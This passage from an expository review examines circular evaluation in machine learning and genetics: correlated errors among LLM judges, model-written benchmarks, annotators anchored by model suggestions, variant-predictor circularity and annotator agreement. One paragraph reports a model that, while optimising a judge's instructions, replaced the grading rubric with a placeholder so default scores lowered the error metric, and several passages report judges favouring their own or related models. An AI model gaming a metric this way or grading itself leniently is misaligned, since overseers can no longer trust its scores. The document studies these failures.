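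More recent models also share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated how much a panel's agreement is worth. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, they provide about as much independent evidence as

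$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

judges whose errors are unrelated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) and *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel to check product labels for online shops, made the same kind of estimate.

| Panel | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
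| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine judges (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Adding more judges soon stops helping. When the correlation between judges' errors is 0.56, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than two independent ones. All nine judges on the panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

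The three frontier judges were right on 91% to 93% of the items, and made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Here too, mistakes in the reference labels could account for part of the correlation. Suppose 3% of the labels were wrong and each judge made independent mistakes on 5% of the items. Each would appear to be right about 92% of the time, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues checked the effect of wrong labels by flipping some at random, and the correlation barely changed. But they report that check for the panel of small models, which made so many errors of their own that a few wrong labels had little effect.

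The evidence is divided on whether it helps to use judges from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. *SynthAVE* found correlations of 0.34 between model families and 0.53 within them, and its panel did better than any single member. The difference may depend on how capable the judges are. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the correlation between frontier and small models was only 0.07, so mixing them made the panel more independent. Adding five small models to the six frontier ones also raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, though the three frontier judges from different companies reached 93.3%. On a second dataset, which was harder for all the judges, the panel of frontier and small models did best, with 71.3%.

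### When annotators see a model's suggestion

To save time, some projects show people a model's label but let them make the final decision. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which assessors who saw a model's answer first were significantly more likely to give the same answer, even when it was demonstrably wrong. They add that tired assessors tend to start approving whatever they see. The resulting labels look like human judgments but contain some of the model's errors.

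Dietz and colleagues don't put a number on the effect, but a project can estimate it by measuring how often the model's suggestions are wrong and how often annotators accept the wrong ones. If 8% of suggestions are wrong and annotators accept half of those, 4% of the final labels repeat the model's mistakes, and those mistakes count as correct if the model is later tested on these items. To find out how often annotators accept wrong suggestions, a project can have some of them label a random set of items without suggestions and compare their labels with those from annotators who saw the suggestions. This check would have been useful for ReImageNet, whose annotators saw model suggestions when choosing labels.

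Dietz and colleagues also propose planting wrong labels among the suggestions and rewarding annotators who catch them. This shows whether annotators are paying attention, but it may overstate how careful they are. Labels changed at random are often absurd, so they are easier to catch than a model's real mistakes, which tend to be plausible.

### Two defences of a model-written benchmark

*Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* makes a detailed case for tests written by AI models, and used GPT-5 Mini to write its own questions and reference answers. It claims that errors in the reference answers don't change how the tested models rank. That claim fails when some of those models are more closely related than others to the model that wrote the answers, as Kim and colleagues found with their substitute answer keys.

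OpenAI's GPT-5 came first on the benchmark, with an average of 4.48 out of 5, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 with 4.31. OpenAI also made GPT-4.1 Mini, one of the three judges, and GPT-5.1, which had checked a sample of the items for quality. The ranking was stable whichever judge the researchers used, which is some evidence that GPT-4.1 Mini did not bias the ranking in GPT-5's favor. But all three judges used the same references, so their agreement can't rule out an advantage from answering like GPT-5 Mini.

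Shared factual errors alone probably don't explain GPT-5's whole lead over Claude Sonnet 4. If a judge gave 5 for repeating a wrong reference and 2 for a correct answer that contradicted it, GPT-5 would have had to repeat wrong references on nearly 6% more of the items than Claude Sonnet 4 to produce that lead. A shared style could raise the score a little on every item.

The other main argument for the benchmark is that using models from several companies removes the circularity. This works best against preferences specific to one company's models. Li and colleagues' leakage scores fell as the judge and writer became less closely related, and the family bias described by Awuni and colleagues would partly cancel out in a panel with equal numbers of judges from each family. Using several companies' models works much less well against errors or preferences that those models share. In Ansari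 and colleagues' study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.3 places in the rankings. Longer answers may have been more complete, but if all the judges overrate length, comparing their judgments won't reveal it.

A different brand name doesn't guarantee a different model. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

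The paper also tries to put an upper bound on the share of references that are wrong. The reasoning is that if a reference contained an invented fact, strong models would answer correctly and lose marks for contradicting it. The strong models scored 3.0 or lower on only 1.7% of the items, which the paper takes as the upper bound. But this figure misses every error that the strong models share. If the reference and the strong models all give the same wrong answer, such as "Jupiter", the models get full marks and the item looks sound. Correcting a test only where a model disagrees with it misses the same kind of error.

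### Circular in principle, or an instrument to calibrate?

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that no improvement in the models can make this kind of grading sound. They divide software tools into three kinds. Observers, such as sensors and databases, report on the world. Computations transform those reports by fixed rules. Generators, such as language models, produce new claims. In their account, a step adds support for a claim only if it brings in new observations or externally validated rules, and a language model's verdict brings in neither. When software records that verdict as evidence, one generator's claim rests on another's. They argue that a stronger judge would not change this, and neither would calibrating the judge by measuring its errors against trusted labels and allowing for them.

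The argument is persuasive when nobody has checked the judge, but much weaker when the judge is calibrated against human labels, which are new observations by Romanchuk and Bondar's own definition. If experts grade a random sample of 200 answers and the judge agrees with them on 180, the result is evidence about the judge that its own verdicts could not provide, and a team can use it to correct the score. Regnault's thermometers also had to be compared with one another before anyone had reason to trust their readings. The experts have to work independently of the judge, and the sample has to resemble the answers the judge will grade.

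Calibration has reduced, but not removed, GPT-4's bias towards models trained on its output. Li and colleagues tested ways to correct this bias, using comparisons that people had already judged. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose a model trained on its output than wrongly rejected it. An instruction in the prompt did not help (the gap went from 17.8 to 18.3). Adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3.

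However, a single calibration may not work for every model. A judge like GPT-5.6 Sol, which grades its own answers much more leniently than other judges do, has a different error rate for its own answers than for Claude's. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating each pair of model and judge separately.

The code-quality benchmark in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* shows how even a careful team can end up with a partly circular test. Senior engineers scored 15 code directories and settled their disagreements by consensus. The team then tuned a model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, on a scale of 1 to 5, and used it to label the other 39 directories. The paper acknowledges that this puts a model in the position it warns against, and explains that "the alternative was having no benchmark at all".

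The 0.3 is probably optimistic, because it comes from the same 15 directories the team used for tuning. Leaving five of them out of the tuning would have given a fairer but very rough estimate. Anyone who uses the benchmark can also score a judge separately on the 15 and the 39. A much smaller error on the 39 would suggest that the judge shares the labelling model's biases.

Calibration can also stop being valid once someone optimises against it. The same team had a second model repeatedly rewrite the judge's instructions and keep whichever version produced scores closest to the reference scores. One rewrite replaced the whole grading rubric with a placeholder, so the judge returned text without ratings and the software filled in a 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because 3 was closer to the human average than the original judge's many 4s and 5s. The paper concludes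 that a judge should only advise, and that fixed mechanical checks should be able to overrule it.

Dietz and colleagues point out two more ways a judge's calibration can go out of date. Companies update or retire the models behind a judge, sometimes without notice, and a judge whose grades matched human grades on last year's systems may not match them on new systems that work differently. A team therefore needs fresh human labels whenever the judge, its instructions or the kind of system under test changes.

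## How did genetics deal with labels that prediction tools had helped to set?

Geneticists faced a version of this problem well before language models could act as graders. Software helps clinicians decide whether a genetic variant causes disease, and researchers then use the clinicians' decisions as labels when they test the software. Geneticists have named some forms of this circularity, and many now also check their software against laboratory experiments.

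### Missense variants and ClinVar

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a missense variant is a change in a gene that swaps one amino acid for another. Some swaps have no noticeable effect and others cause severe disease. About 75 million missense variants are possible in humans, and clinical databases cover roughly 0.2% of them, according to *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* (Kayaalp, Çil and colleagues, 2025). When a laboratory finds a variant in a patient that isn't in those databases, it often can't say whether the variant is harmful.

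Variant effect predictors are programs that estimate how harmful a genetic variant is. The older ones rely mostly on evolution. If nearly every species has the same amino acid at some position, a change there is probably harmful. Many later ones learn from variants that clinicians have classified as pathogenic (disease-causing) or benign. *From conservation scores to language models* (Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 174 predictors and found that about 30% also take as inputs the scores of other predictors trained on such labels.

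Labels usually come from ClinVar, a public archive that opened in 2013. Genetic testing laboratories submit most of its classifications, and Bulloni and colleagues describe it as the standard ground truth for the field.

### The two types of circularity

In *The evaluation of tools used to predict the impact of missense variants*, Grimm, Azencott and colleagues (2015) tested ten tools on five datasets and described two ways a tool's score could be inflated.

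Type 1 circularity is ordinary leakage, in which the test includes variants from the tool's training data. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Performance of Prediction Algorithms on Clinically Relevant Missense Variants* compared seven tools on data with and without this overlap. All seven scored higher with the overlap, and their ranking changed.

Removing a tool's training variants from the test set is the obvious way to avoid circularity, but testers don't always know which variants to remove. *Clinical significance of genetic variation in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy*, a comparison of tools for an inherited heart disease, could not fully check REVEL and FATHMM, two widely used predictors. Their pathogenic training variants came from the Human Gene Mutation Database (HGMD), whose licence prevented the developers from publishing the list. When a predictor uses other predictors' scores, testers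 also need to check what each of those predictors was trained on.

Type 2 circularity involves different variants from the same gene. Suppose 90 of the 100 classified variants in gene A are harmful, and 10 of the 100 in gene B. A tool that labels every variant in A harmful and every variant in B harmless is right 90% of the time. But a clinician whose patient has a new variant in gene A learns nothing about that variant, because the tool would label any other variant in gene A harmful too.

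In real databases, the share of variants classified as pathogenic differs enough between genes that knowing a variant's gene helps predict its label. *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data* (Rastogi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested a rule that gave every variant in a gene the same score, the share of that gene's previously classified variants that were pathogenic. On 10,456 newly classified variants, the rule reached an AUROC of 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing. It did about as well as the best measure of evolutionary conservation in the study.

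FATHMM seems to have learned something similar. *Enhancing missense variant pathogenicity prediction with protein language models using VariPred* compared tools on two test sets, one of genes whose variants all have the same label and one of genes whose variants have both labels. FATHMM came first on the single-label genes, with a correlation of 0.327 between its predictions and the labels. On the mixed genes its correlation was 0.183, while VariPred, the paper's new tool, reached 0.466.

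Testing on new variants doesn't remove type 2 circularity, because the next hundred variants from gene A will probably be mostly harmful too. It is also hard to say how much credit a tool should get for using differences between genes. Rastogi and colleagues point out that some genes really tolerate changes better than others, while in other cases the imbalance reflects which genes and diseases researchers have studied.

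### When a prediction becomes evidence for the label

Both of those types concern a tool's training data. A third arises when clinicians use the tool's predictions to help label variants, which can inflate its score even if it was not trained on the variant or the gene.

Laboratories classify variants under guidelines that two American professional bodies published in 2015. The guidelines combine several kinds of evidence, including how common a variant is, experimental results and software predictions. At first, a prediction counted only as "supporting" evidence, the weakest grade. In 2022, new recommendations allowed high scores from some well-calibrated tools to count for more. A high score from the prediction tool REVEL can therefore help to get a variant labeled "pathogenic". When a later benchmark uses that label, REVEL's measured accuracy rises because it agrees with a label it helped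 to set, and similar tools benefit too.

Rastogi and colleagues warn that this may have inflated some of their own results, but they don't estimate by how much. Two of their findings are consistent with this but don't confirm it. All the tools they compared did better on pathogenic variants from ClinVar than on those from HGMD, which collects variants from research papers. This could be because HGMD probably contains more mistakes, or because ClinVar's variants may be easier, but ClinVar's submitters also follow guidelines that count predictions as evidence. Nearly all the tools also did better on variants that several laboratories had classified in the same way, and a few got a perfect score. Those labels could be more accurate, or the laboratories could have relied on the same software, but there were only 47 such variants, too few to tell.

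The effect of allele frequency, the share of gene copies in a population that have the variant, is easier to see. The guidelines treat a frequency above 5% as enough to call a variant benign, and lower frequencies can also count as strong evidence that it is. A tool that takes frequency as an input is therefore using something close to a defining feature of the benign label. Even after Rastogi and colleagues removed the variants above 5%, the best tools that used frequency reached 0.92, against 0.88 for the best without it.

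Rarer variants are more likely to be harmful, so some of the advantage from using variant frequency is genuine. One tool, BayesDel, comes in versions with and without frequency. The version with it did about 4% better overall, but the version without it was better at telling the very rarest benign variants from pathogenic ones, a distinction that clinicians find hard.

### Date limits and balanced genes

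The study by Rastogi and colleagues shows how carefully the field now builds a clinical test. It was part of a long-running contest in which teams submit predictions before the answers exist. The researchers assessed 60 tools on variants that entered ClinVar or HGMD after the contest closed in October 2021. They excluded any variant already labelled in three major databases, and any that changed the same amino acid position as one of those variants. An earlier study, *Evaluation of in silico algorithms for use with ACMG/AMP clinical variant interpretation guidelines*, had similarly tested REVEL on variants from after its training data ended.

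To deal with type 2 circularity, Rastogi and colleagues also made a smaller test of 2,140 variants, with equal numbers of pathogenic and benign variants from each gene. Many tools did worse on it, especially those that combine other tools' scores, but tools that had never trained on disease labels did not. One would expect this if the other tools had partly learned which genes' variants are usually labelled pathogenic. A stricter method, which Bulloni and colleagues call the gold standard, sorts proteins into families with similar sequences and keeps whole families out of training.

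None of these controls prevents a prediction from influencing the label. A date limit may make that problem worse, because the newest labels, though safest from type 1 circularity, are also the most likely to rest partly on modern prediction tools. Older labels are free of that influence, but the tools have often trained on them.

### Measuring thousands of variants directly

An experiment can avoid both problems, because it measures what a variant does to the protein without using anyone's classification. Testing variants one at a time is slow and expensive, but a multiplexed assay of variant effect tests thousands of variants of one gene together.

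In the assay for MSH2, for example, a gene whose protein helps repair mistakes in DNA, researchers took human cells without a working MSH2 gene and gave them mutant versions of it. They then added a drug that is toxic to cells whose repair system works. Cells with a damaged version grew better than the rest, so the growth of cells with each variant showed how badly it had damaged the protein. In other assays, cells glow if the protein folds properly, or survive only if it does its job.

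In *Variant effect predictor correlation with functional assays is reflective of clinical classification performance*, Livesey and Marsh (2025) compared 97 predictors with assays of 36 human proteins, covering 207,460 variants. They left out all variants in ClinVar or in gnomAD, a large collection of variants from the general population. They then ranked 83 of the predictors by how well they separated ClinVar's pathogenic variants from gnomAD's variants, this time without removing training variants. Both rankings compared the tools within one protein at a time, so a tool could not score better just by favoring genes whose variants are mostly harmful.

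Tools that use no human population or clinical data ranked almost the same on the clinical test as on the assays, with a correlation of 0.98 between their results on the two. For tools trained on clinical labels, the correlation was 0.84, and many of them did relatively better on the clinical test. SNPred and MetaRNN ranked first and second on the clinical test, but 13th and 18th on the assays.

Livesey and Marsh think the shift almost certainly reflects circularity. Some of it could reflect real skill, since a tool trained on diagnoses may learn which kinds of protein damage lead to disease, and that would not raise its score against an assay. But the clinical test still includes variants the tools were trained on, so circularity probably explains a good deal of the shift.

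The assays were not entirely independent of the tools either. Many experiments produce several sets of scores. To avoid unusual datasets, Livesey and Marsh used the set for each protein that had the highest median correlation with all the predictors. This choice probably makes the predictors look somewhat more accurate than they are, and it could favour tools that resemble the majority.

### FuncVEP and its clinical twin

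Kayaalp and colleagues used functional data to train a predictor, FuncVEP, as well as to test it. They trained it on 18,556 variants labeled "damaging" or "neutral" by their effect on the protein, not on the patient. They also trained a second model, ClinVEP, with the same inputs but with ClinVar's labels. Each model has one version that includes existing predictors' scores among its inputs, one that leaves out the clinically trained predictors, and one that uses no predictor scores.

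The team tried to avoid both type 1 and type 2 circularity. They deleted existing predictors' scores for any variants those predictors had been trained on, balanced the labels within each gene, and kept every model's training variants out of its tests. The table gives the AUROC on ClinVar labels and on functional labels.

| Model | Clinical test | Functional test |
|---|---|---|
| FuncVEP, all predictor scores | 0.993 | 0.97 |
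| FuncVEP, no clinically trained predictors | 0.972 | 0.96 |
| FuncVEP, no predictor scores | 0.948 | 0.95 |
| ClinVEP, all predictor scores | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Best existing predictor on that test | 0.992 | 0.87 |

ClinVEP was almost perfect on the kind of label it had learned from and much worse on the other kind, while FuncVEP did well on both. Each model had an advantage on its own data, where it was tested on a held-out tenth of the dataset it had trained on, but FuncVEP scored no lower on ClinVEP's labels. This is good evidence against taking ClinVEP's score of 1.00 at face value.

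FuncVEP's result on the clinical test is weaker evidence that functional training alone can predict clinical labels. Kayaalp and colleagues write that FuncVEP beat all the existing tools "despite having no exposure to clinical data during training". But the version that did so uses scores from clinically trained predictors as inputs, and the team's own analysis found that these were the most influential. Deleting a predictor's scores for its training variants stops it from passing on memorised labels, but its scores for other variants still reflect what it learned from clinical labels.

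Small differences in score between the versions correspond to large differences in error rate. With all the scores, FuncVEP ranks a harmless variant above a harmful one in about 0.7% of pairs. This rises to 2.8% without the clinically trained predictors and 5.2% without any predictor scores. Not all of that increase is due to circularity, because the predictors also summarise real biology. Still, the last version's score of 0.948 is the fairest measure of FuncVEP's performance without help from older tools, and several existing predictors score higher.

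Even that version had some exposure to clinical judgements through its training labels. One source of labels was ClinVar, where a language model searched laboratories' submissions for descriptions of experiments. Laboratories write those submissions to justify a classification, so they may be more likely to mention experiments that support it. For the multiplexed assays, the team started with 274 studies, calibrated them against ClinVar's labels and kept the 26 that passed a performance threshold. Assays that disagreed with clinicians were presumably less likely to pass.

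Of the 9,199 neutral variants, 6,641 were labeled without experimental evidence. The team took them from the general population and assumed they were harmless, giving more weight to the more common variants. These labels had less weight in training than the others, but they make up over a third of the dataset, so it is hard to call the training data exclusively functional. Clinicians also treat common variants as benign, so these labels partly follow the same rule as ClinVar's.

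FuncVEP did less well on tests further removed from ClinVar. The team tried the predictors on new mutations in children with developmental disorders, where the label depends on whether the child is ill and not on anyone's view of the mutation. FuncVEP's best version scored 0.78, just behind an existing tool, popEVE, at 0.79. For disorders of brain development, the leading tools all scored about 0.65. No tool could come close to 1, because the labels count every new mutation in an affected child as harmful and many are not. But this noise affects every tool, and FuncVEP no longer had a lead.

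Kayaalp and colleagues recommend the version with all the predictor scores for clinical use, because it leaves the fewest variants unclassified. If laboratories follow that advice, old ClinVar labels will influence new ones through the predictors trained on them.

### Damaged proteins and healthy people

Even a perfect assay would not show a clinician whether a variant causes disease. A variant can badly damage a protein without making anyone ill, for instance if the person's other copy of the gene makes enough working protein. A variant can also cause disease in a way that a particular assay doesn't measure. Livesey and Marsh (2026), in *Why variant effect predictors and multiplexed assays agree and disagree*, examined such cases in 40 proteins.

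One assay of the protein parkin measured whether it folds and survives in the cell, so it missed variants that leave parkin intact but disable the part that does its chemical work. Three pathogenic variants in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, probably interfere with splicing, the step in which a cell cuts and joins a gene's message before building the protein. An experiment that edited the gene in its natural place detected all three. Other experiments missed them because they gave cells a copy of the gene that needed no splicing. Nearly all the predictors missed them too.

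The variant A53T in the gene SNCA causes Parkinson's disease, but neither approach identified it as harmful. Its assay result was close to average, which is weak evidence either way. Predictors based on evolution classified it as harmless because the amino acid it introduces is the most common one at that position in related proteins. Livesey and Marsh suggest that evolution may not have removed the variant because the disease starts after people have had their children.

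Assays that measured a protein's main activity separated pathogenic variants from presumably harmless ones about as well as the leading predictors, but those that measured growth, binding, stability or transport usually did worse. An assay can still be a useful check when it is no more accurate than a predictor, because its errors are different. The ten predictors in the study had an average correlation of 0.84 with one another and only 0.43 with the assays. Most predictors rely heavily on evolutionary conservation, so agreement among them is weak evidence, as is agreement among language models trained on the same text.

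Assays can lose their independence too, because the guidelines let laboratories cite them as strong evidence for a label. The MSH2 variant S612P puts the amino acid proline into a part of the protein that proline tends to disrupt. All ten predictors classified it as harmful, and several nearby variants are known to cause disease. But the MSH2 assay found no damage, and ClinVar lists the variant as "likely benign". Livesey and Marsh found that the evidence for that label included the MSH2 assay, yet anyone who tested the assay against ClinVar would count S612P as a success.

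Rastogi and colleagues want clinical databases to record the evidence behind each classification. Testers could then leave out labels that depend on the predictor or assay they are testing.

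## Can human annotators supply an independent standard?

Geneticists could check labels against laboratory experiments. Most machine learning projects have to rely on people, so they ask several annotators to label each item and measure how well the annotators agree. But the labels are an independent reference only if the annotators don't share the model's mistakes, and annotators who agree with each other may still share them.

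### How several opinions become one label

The usual method is a majority vote, in which several annotators label each item separately and the most common answer becomes the reference label. For numerical ratings, projects usually take the average. The number of annotators is often small. Wong and colleagues cite a review of language research in which 57% of the experiments with human evaluators collected three judgements per item.

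Medical projects often rely on small panels of experts. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes how the makers of several hospital tools produced their labels. For a tool that estimates the age of a child's bones from an X-ray, the label was the average of three radiologists' assessments. For a tool that outlines brain tumours, one of four experts drew each outline, and a certified neuroradiologist then revised and approved it. When a senior reviewer chooses between conflicting labels, this is called adjudication.

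Voting works well against mistakes that annotators make separately. If each annotator is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time and a majority vote of five 84%. But when an item misleads most annotators, adding votes makes the result more likely to be wrong. If an item misleads 60% of annotators, a majority vote of five is wrong 68% of the time and a majority vote of 101 about 98%.

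Combining labels from several annotators can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) gives an example with known answers in which one classifier is slightly better than another. Scoring them against a single annotator's labels ranks them correctly, but scoring them against the combined labels of a panel of three puts the worse one first.

Some teams discuss their disagreements instead of voting. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021) used discussion because its team's agreement was too low for them to trust a vote. Discussion can correct a mistake that a vote would have kept, but it also lets one confident person persuade the rest. Riezler quotes a warning from Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL* that labels reached through discussion can't be used to measure reproducibility. A team can avoid this problem by saving everyone's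 labels before the discussion starts.

### What agreement measures

Suppose two annotators each sort the same 100 online comments into abusive and acceptable.

| | Second annotator: abusive | Second annotator: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: abusive | 5 | 5 |
| First annotator: acceptable | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 comments, which sounds impressive. But each of them calls only 10% of the comments abusive. Two people who handed out labels at random at that rate would both say "abusive" 1% of the time and both say "acceptable" 81% of the time, so they would agree on about 82 comments. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

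$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If each annotator had called half the comments abusive, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% observed agreement would give a kappa of 0.8.

Now suppose that 20 of the 100 comments really are abusive, but only 10 of these contain a swear word, and none of the acceptable comments do. The project's guideline mistakenly tells annotators to mark a comment as abusive only if it contains a swear word. Two careful annotators will both mark the 10 comments with swear words and miss the other 10, so their kappa is 1. A program that looks up words in a list of swear words would also get a perfect score on these labels, while missing half of the abusive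 comments.

Independent annotators who agree have absorbed the same instructions and will probably apply them consistently to new texts, but their labels may still be wrong. Artstein (2012) compares this to a thermometer that gives consistent readings but has not been calibrated properly.

Projects also check annotators by hiding "gold" questions, which have known answers, among the ordinary ones and dropping anyone who misses too many. This is an independent test if the answers come from an outside source, but they often come from a vote among other annotators. According to *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), many projects use such majority labels to score both annotators and models. In the project with the swear-word guideline, an annotator who recognised politely worded insults as abuse would fail the gold questions that contained them. The project would then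 drop the one person who had noticed the problem, and agreement among the others would rise.

Gold answers based on a few votes can also depend on luck. In the same study, many people judged whether conversations were safe, and their opinions were almost evenly split on about a quarter of the conversations. When opinion is evenly split, three randomly chosen annotators will still all agree a quarter of the time.

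### Does a second vote give the same answer?

Averaging can turn unreliable ratings into very reliable ones. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, twice repeated the labelling of WordSim-353, a benchmark in which 13 people rate how similar two words are. On a scale like kappa's, the reliability of a single rating was 0.574, but the reliability of the average of 13 was 0.940. A formula from 1910 predicts almost exactly this. If single ratings have reliability $r$, the average of $k$ ratings has reliability

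$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

which for 13 ratings gives 0.946. The formula counts everything the raters have in common as signal, including a shared mistake. If nearly everyone rates "coffee" and "cup" as similar because the two go together, the average will be a very reliable record of that confusion.

No equivalent formula exists for majority votes, so the only way to measure their reliability is to repeat the vote. Wong and colleagues did this for nine of the ten datasets that Northcutt and colleagues had audited. In that audit, five online workers had voted on each label that a model flagged. Wong and colleagues hired five new workers per item and compared the two sets of verdicts using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. The last column comes from a smaller trial with more experienced workers.

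| Dataset | Agreement between votes | Agreement by chance | Reliability | Reliability, experienced workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (forum posts) | 76.3% | 74.2% | 0.075 | 0.306 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 64.8% | 62.0% | 0.074 | 0.644 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 59.0% | 55.9% | 0.071 | 0.379 |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs) | 82.5% | 71.7% | 0.384 | 0.457 |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 76.7% | 61.9% | 0.387 | 0.668 |
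| CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs) | 79.9% | 64.8% | 0.428 | 0.777 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 86.0% | 70.4% | 0.526 | 0.578 |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 87.2% | 69.3% | 0.582 | 0.756 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 71.8% | 50.2% | 0.435 | 0.444 |

The reliability of the majority vote was statistically indistinguishable from zero for the three text datasets. It was higher for the image datasets, but none reached 0.6, a common minimum in medical research.

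These figures don't describe the whole benchmarks, because the items were ones a model had flagged, which are often hard for people too. The repeat also left out the example images that the original workers saw for some tasks. The two votes found errors at similar overall rates, so the number of wrong labels among the flagged film reviews may be repeatable. But which reviews a vote identifies as mislabeled is close to random, and someone correcting the test set needs to know which labels are wrong.

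In a trial covering only 100 items per dataset, experienced workers gave more reliable verdicts on all nine datasets. Some of the gain may come from the trial's design, because it compared two new votes held under the same conditions, whereas the main study compared a new vote with one from the earlier study. But individual workers also agreed with each other more, so their experience probably helped.

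A majority vote can be stable even when agreement between individual annotators is low. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) describes a task in which annotators agreed only fairly well, yet majority votes from repeated rounds were correlated and did not differ significantly. A project therefore has to repeat at least part of its own labelling to know how stable its votes are.

### Do lay annotators break the circle?

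Riezler proposes using lay annotators to avoid circular labelling. The proposal builds on advice from Klaus Krippendorff, who developed the alpha statistic, that annotators should be easy to find, follow explicit written instructions and work independently of one another. Experts often don't meet these conditions because their agreement can depend on unwritten knowledge, so an outsider with the same instructions might label the items differently.

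Lay annotators don't have this unspoken knowledge, so a researcher who hires them has to break the task into simple steps and describe them without technical terms. Riezler argues that circularity then disappears, because the theory's terms can't be communicated directly to people who have never studied it. Riezler suggests that if crowdworkers agree well enough, their labels are probably independent of the theory.

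But instructions can apply a theory without using its terms. For example, the linguist's negation test for presuppositions could be written as "Add 'not' to the sentence. If it still suggests that Anna used to smoke, choose A." Anyone can follow that without having heard of presupposition, and the labels will contain the same errors as the linguist's. High agreement won't reveal the problem, as the swear-word guideline shows. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) also mentions shared guidelines as a reason annotators might agree.

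A better question is, "If someone told you this, would you think that Anna used to smoke?" The answers then depend on how people understand the sentence, and they could show that the negation test fails for some sentences. The labels are independent more because of the question than because the annotators lack training.

Some tasks need experts. Högberg and colleagues give the example of finding a malignant tumour in a scan. Most people can't do this, so their labels would be independent of the radiologist's theory but useless. Even professionals with written instructions may not agree. Cabitza, Ciucci and Rasoini (2018), in *A giant with feet of clay*, cite a study in which three professional coders followed the same instructions to translate clinical records into standard terms. All three chose the same core concept only 33% of the time.

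On other questions, the lay person is the better authority. Patients can misremember or exaggerate their pain, but they feel it directly. Cabitza, Ciucci and Rasoini also cite a comparison of patients and cardiologists on angina, a chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart. The cardiologists had recorded no angina for about a quarter of the patients who reported it every day or every week. A model trained and tested on the cardiologists' notes could repeat that omission without lowering its test score.

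### What the hospital labels left out

Experts may also have to label items in a way that differs from their normal practice. Lebovitz and colleagues spent 11 months in 2019 observing how radiologists at a large American hospital decided whether to adopt five AI tools. The tools' published results were impressive, with an AUROC of 0.989 for the bone-age tool and 0.93 for the mammogram tool, which was 0.11 above the radiologists' figure. But when the hospital tried the tools on its own patients, none of the five met expectations, and one radiologist called the brain-tumour tool's outlines "atrocious".

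The radiologists looked for reasons and began to question the labels. Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish between "know-what", the conclusion an expert records, and "know-how", the practices by which an expert reaches it. Normally, a radiologist compares a mammogram with the patient's earlier ones, and not doing so counts as malpractice. The radiologists who read images for the mammogram study saw only the current image, because the developers wanted a fair comparison with a model that was also given only one. A breast ultrasound tool used two cropped images and did not use clinical information that its users considered very important.

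When annotators label an image using only what the model sees, they can make the same errors as the model. Suppose a small shadow looks harmless on its own but was not there last year. A radiologist who sees only the new image will probably call it harmless, and so will the model, so the test will count the model's answer as correct. In the clinic, the radiologist would have had last year's image and might have ordered a biopsy.

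The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, because several other things could have gone wrong. According to Lebovitz and colleagues, the mammogram tool's labels came from biopsies, so the missing images matter mainly for the claim that it outperformed radiologists. The hospital's trial used a less rigorous label, one radiologist's opinion. The brain-tumour tool was trained on research-quality images that were cleaner than the hospital's, and the hospital's radiologists may have learned to judge bone age by a different standard from the developers'.

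The hospital's labels had problems too. When the team displayed one of its own brain-tumour outlines, they found patchy areas in the core of the tumour and disagreed about where the outline should go. The hospital still went ahead with three tools. The existing method of measuring brain tumours was so poor that the radiologists thought almost anything would improve on it. They could also tolerate mistakes from a chest X-ray tool that only moved urgent cases up the queue, because a radiologist would still read every image. For the two breast cancer tools, the radiologists couldn't tell whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

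### When annotators disagree and nobody is wrong

If ten people read a sarcastic comment and six find it abusive, the other four may still have understood it. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues against treating such differences as noise. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) want projects to preserve the different opinions when they build a ground truth, an approach they call perspectivism.

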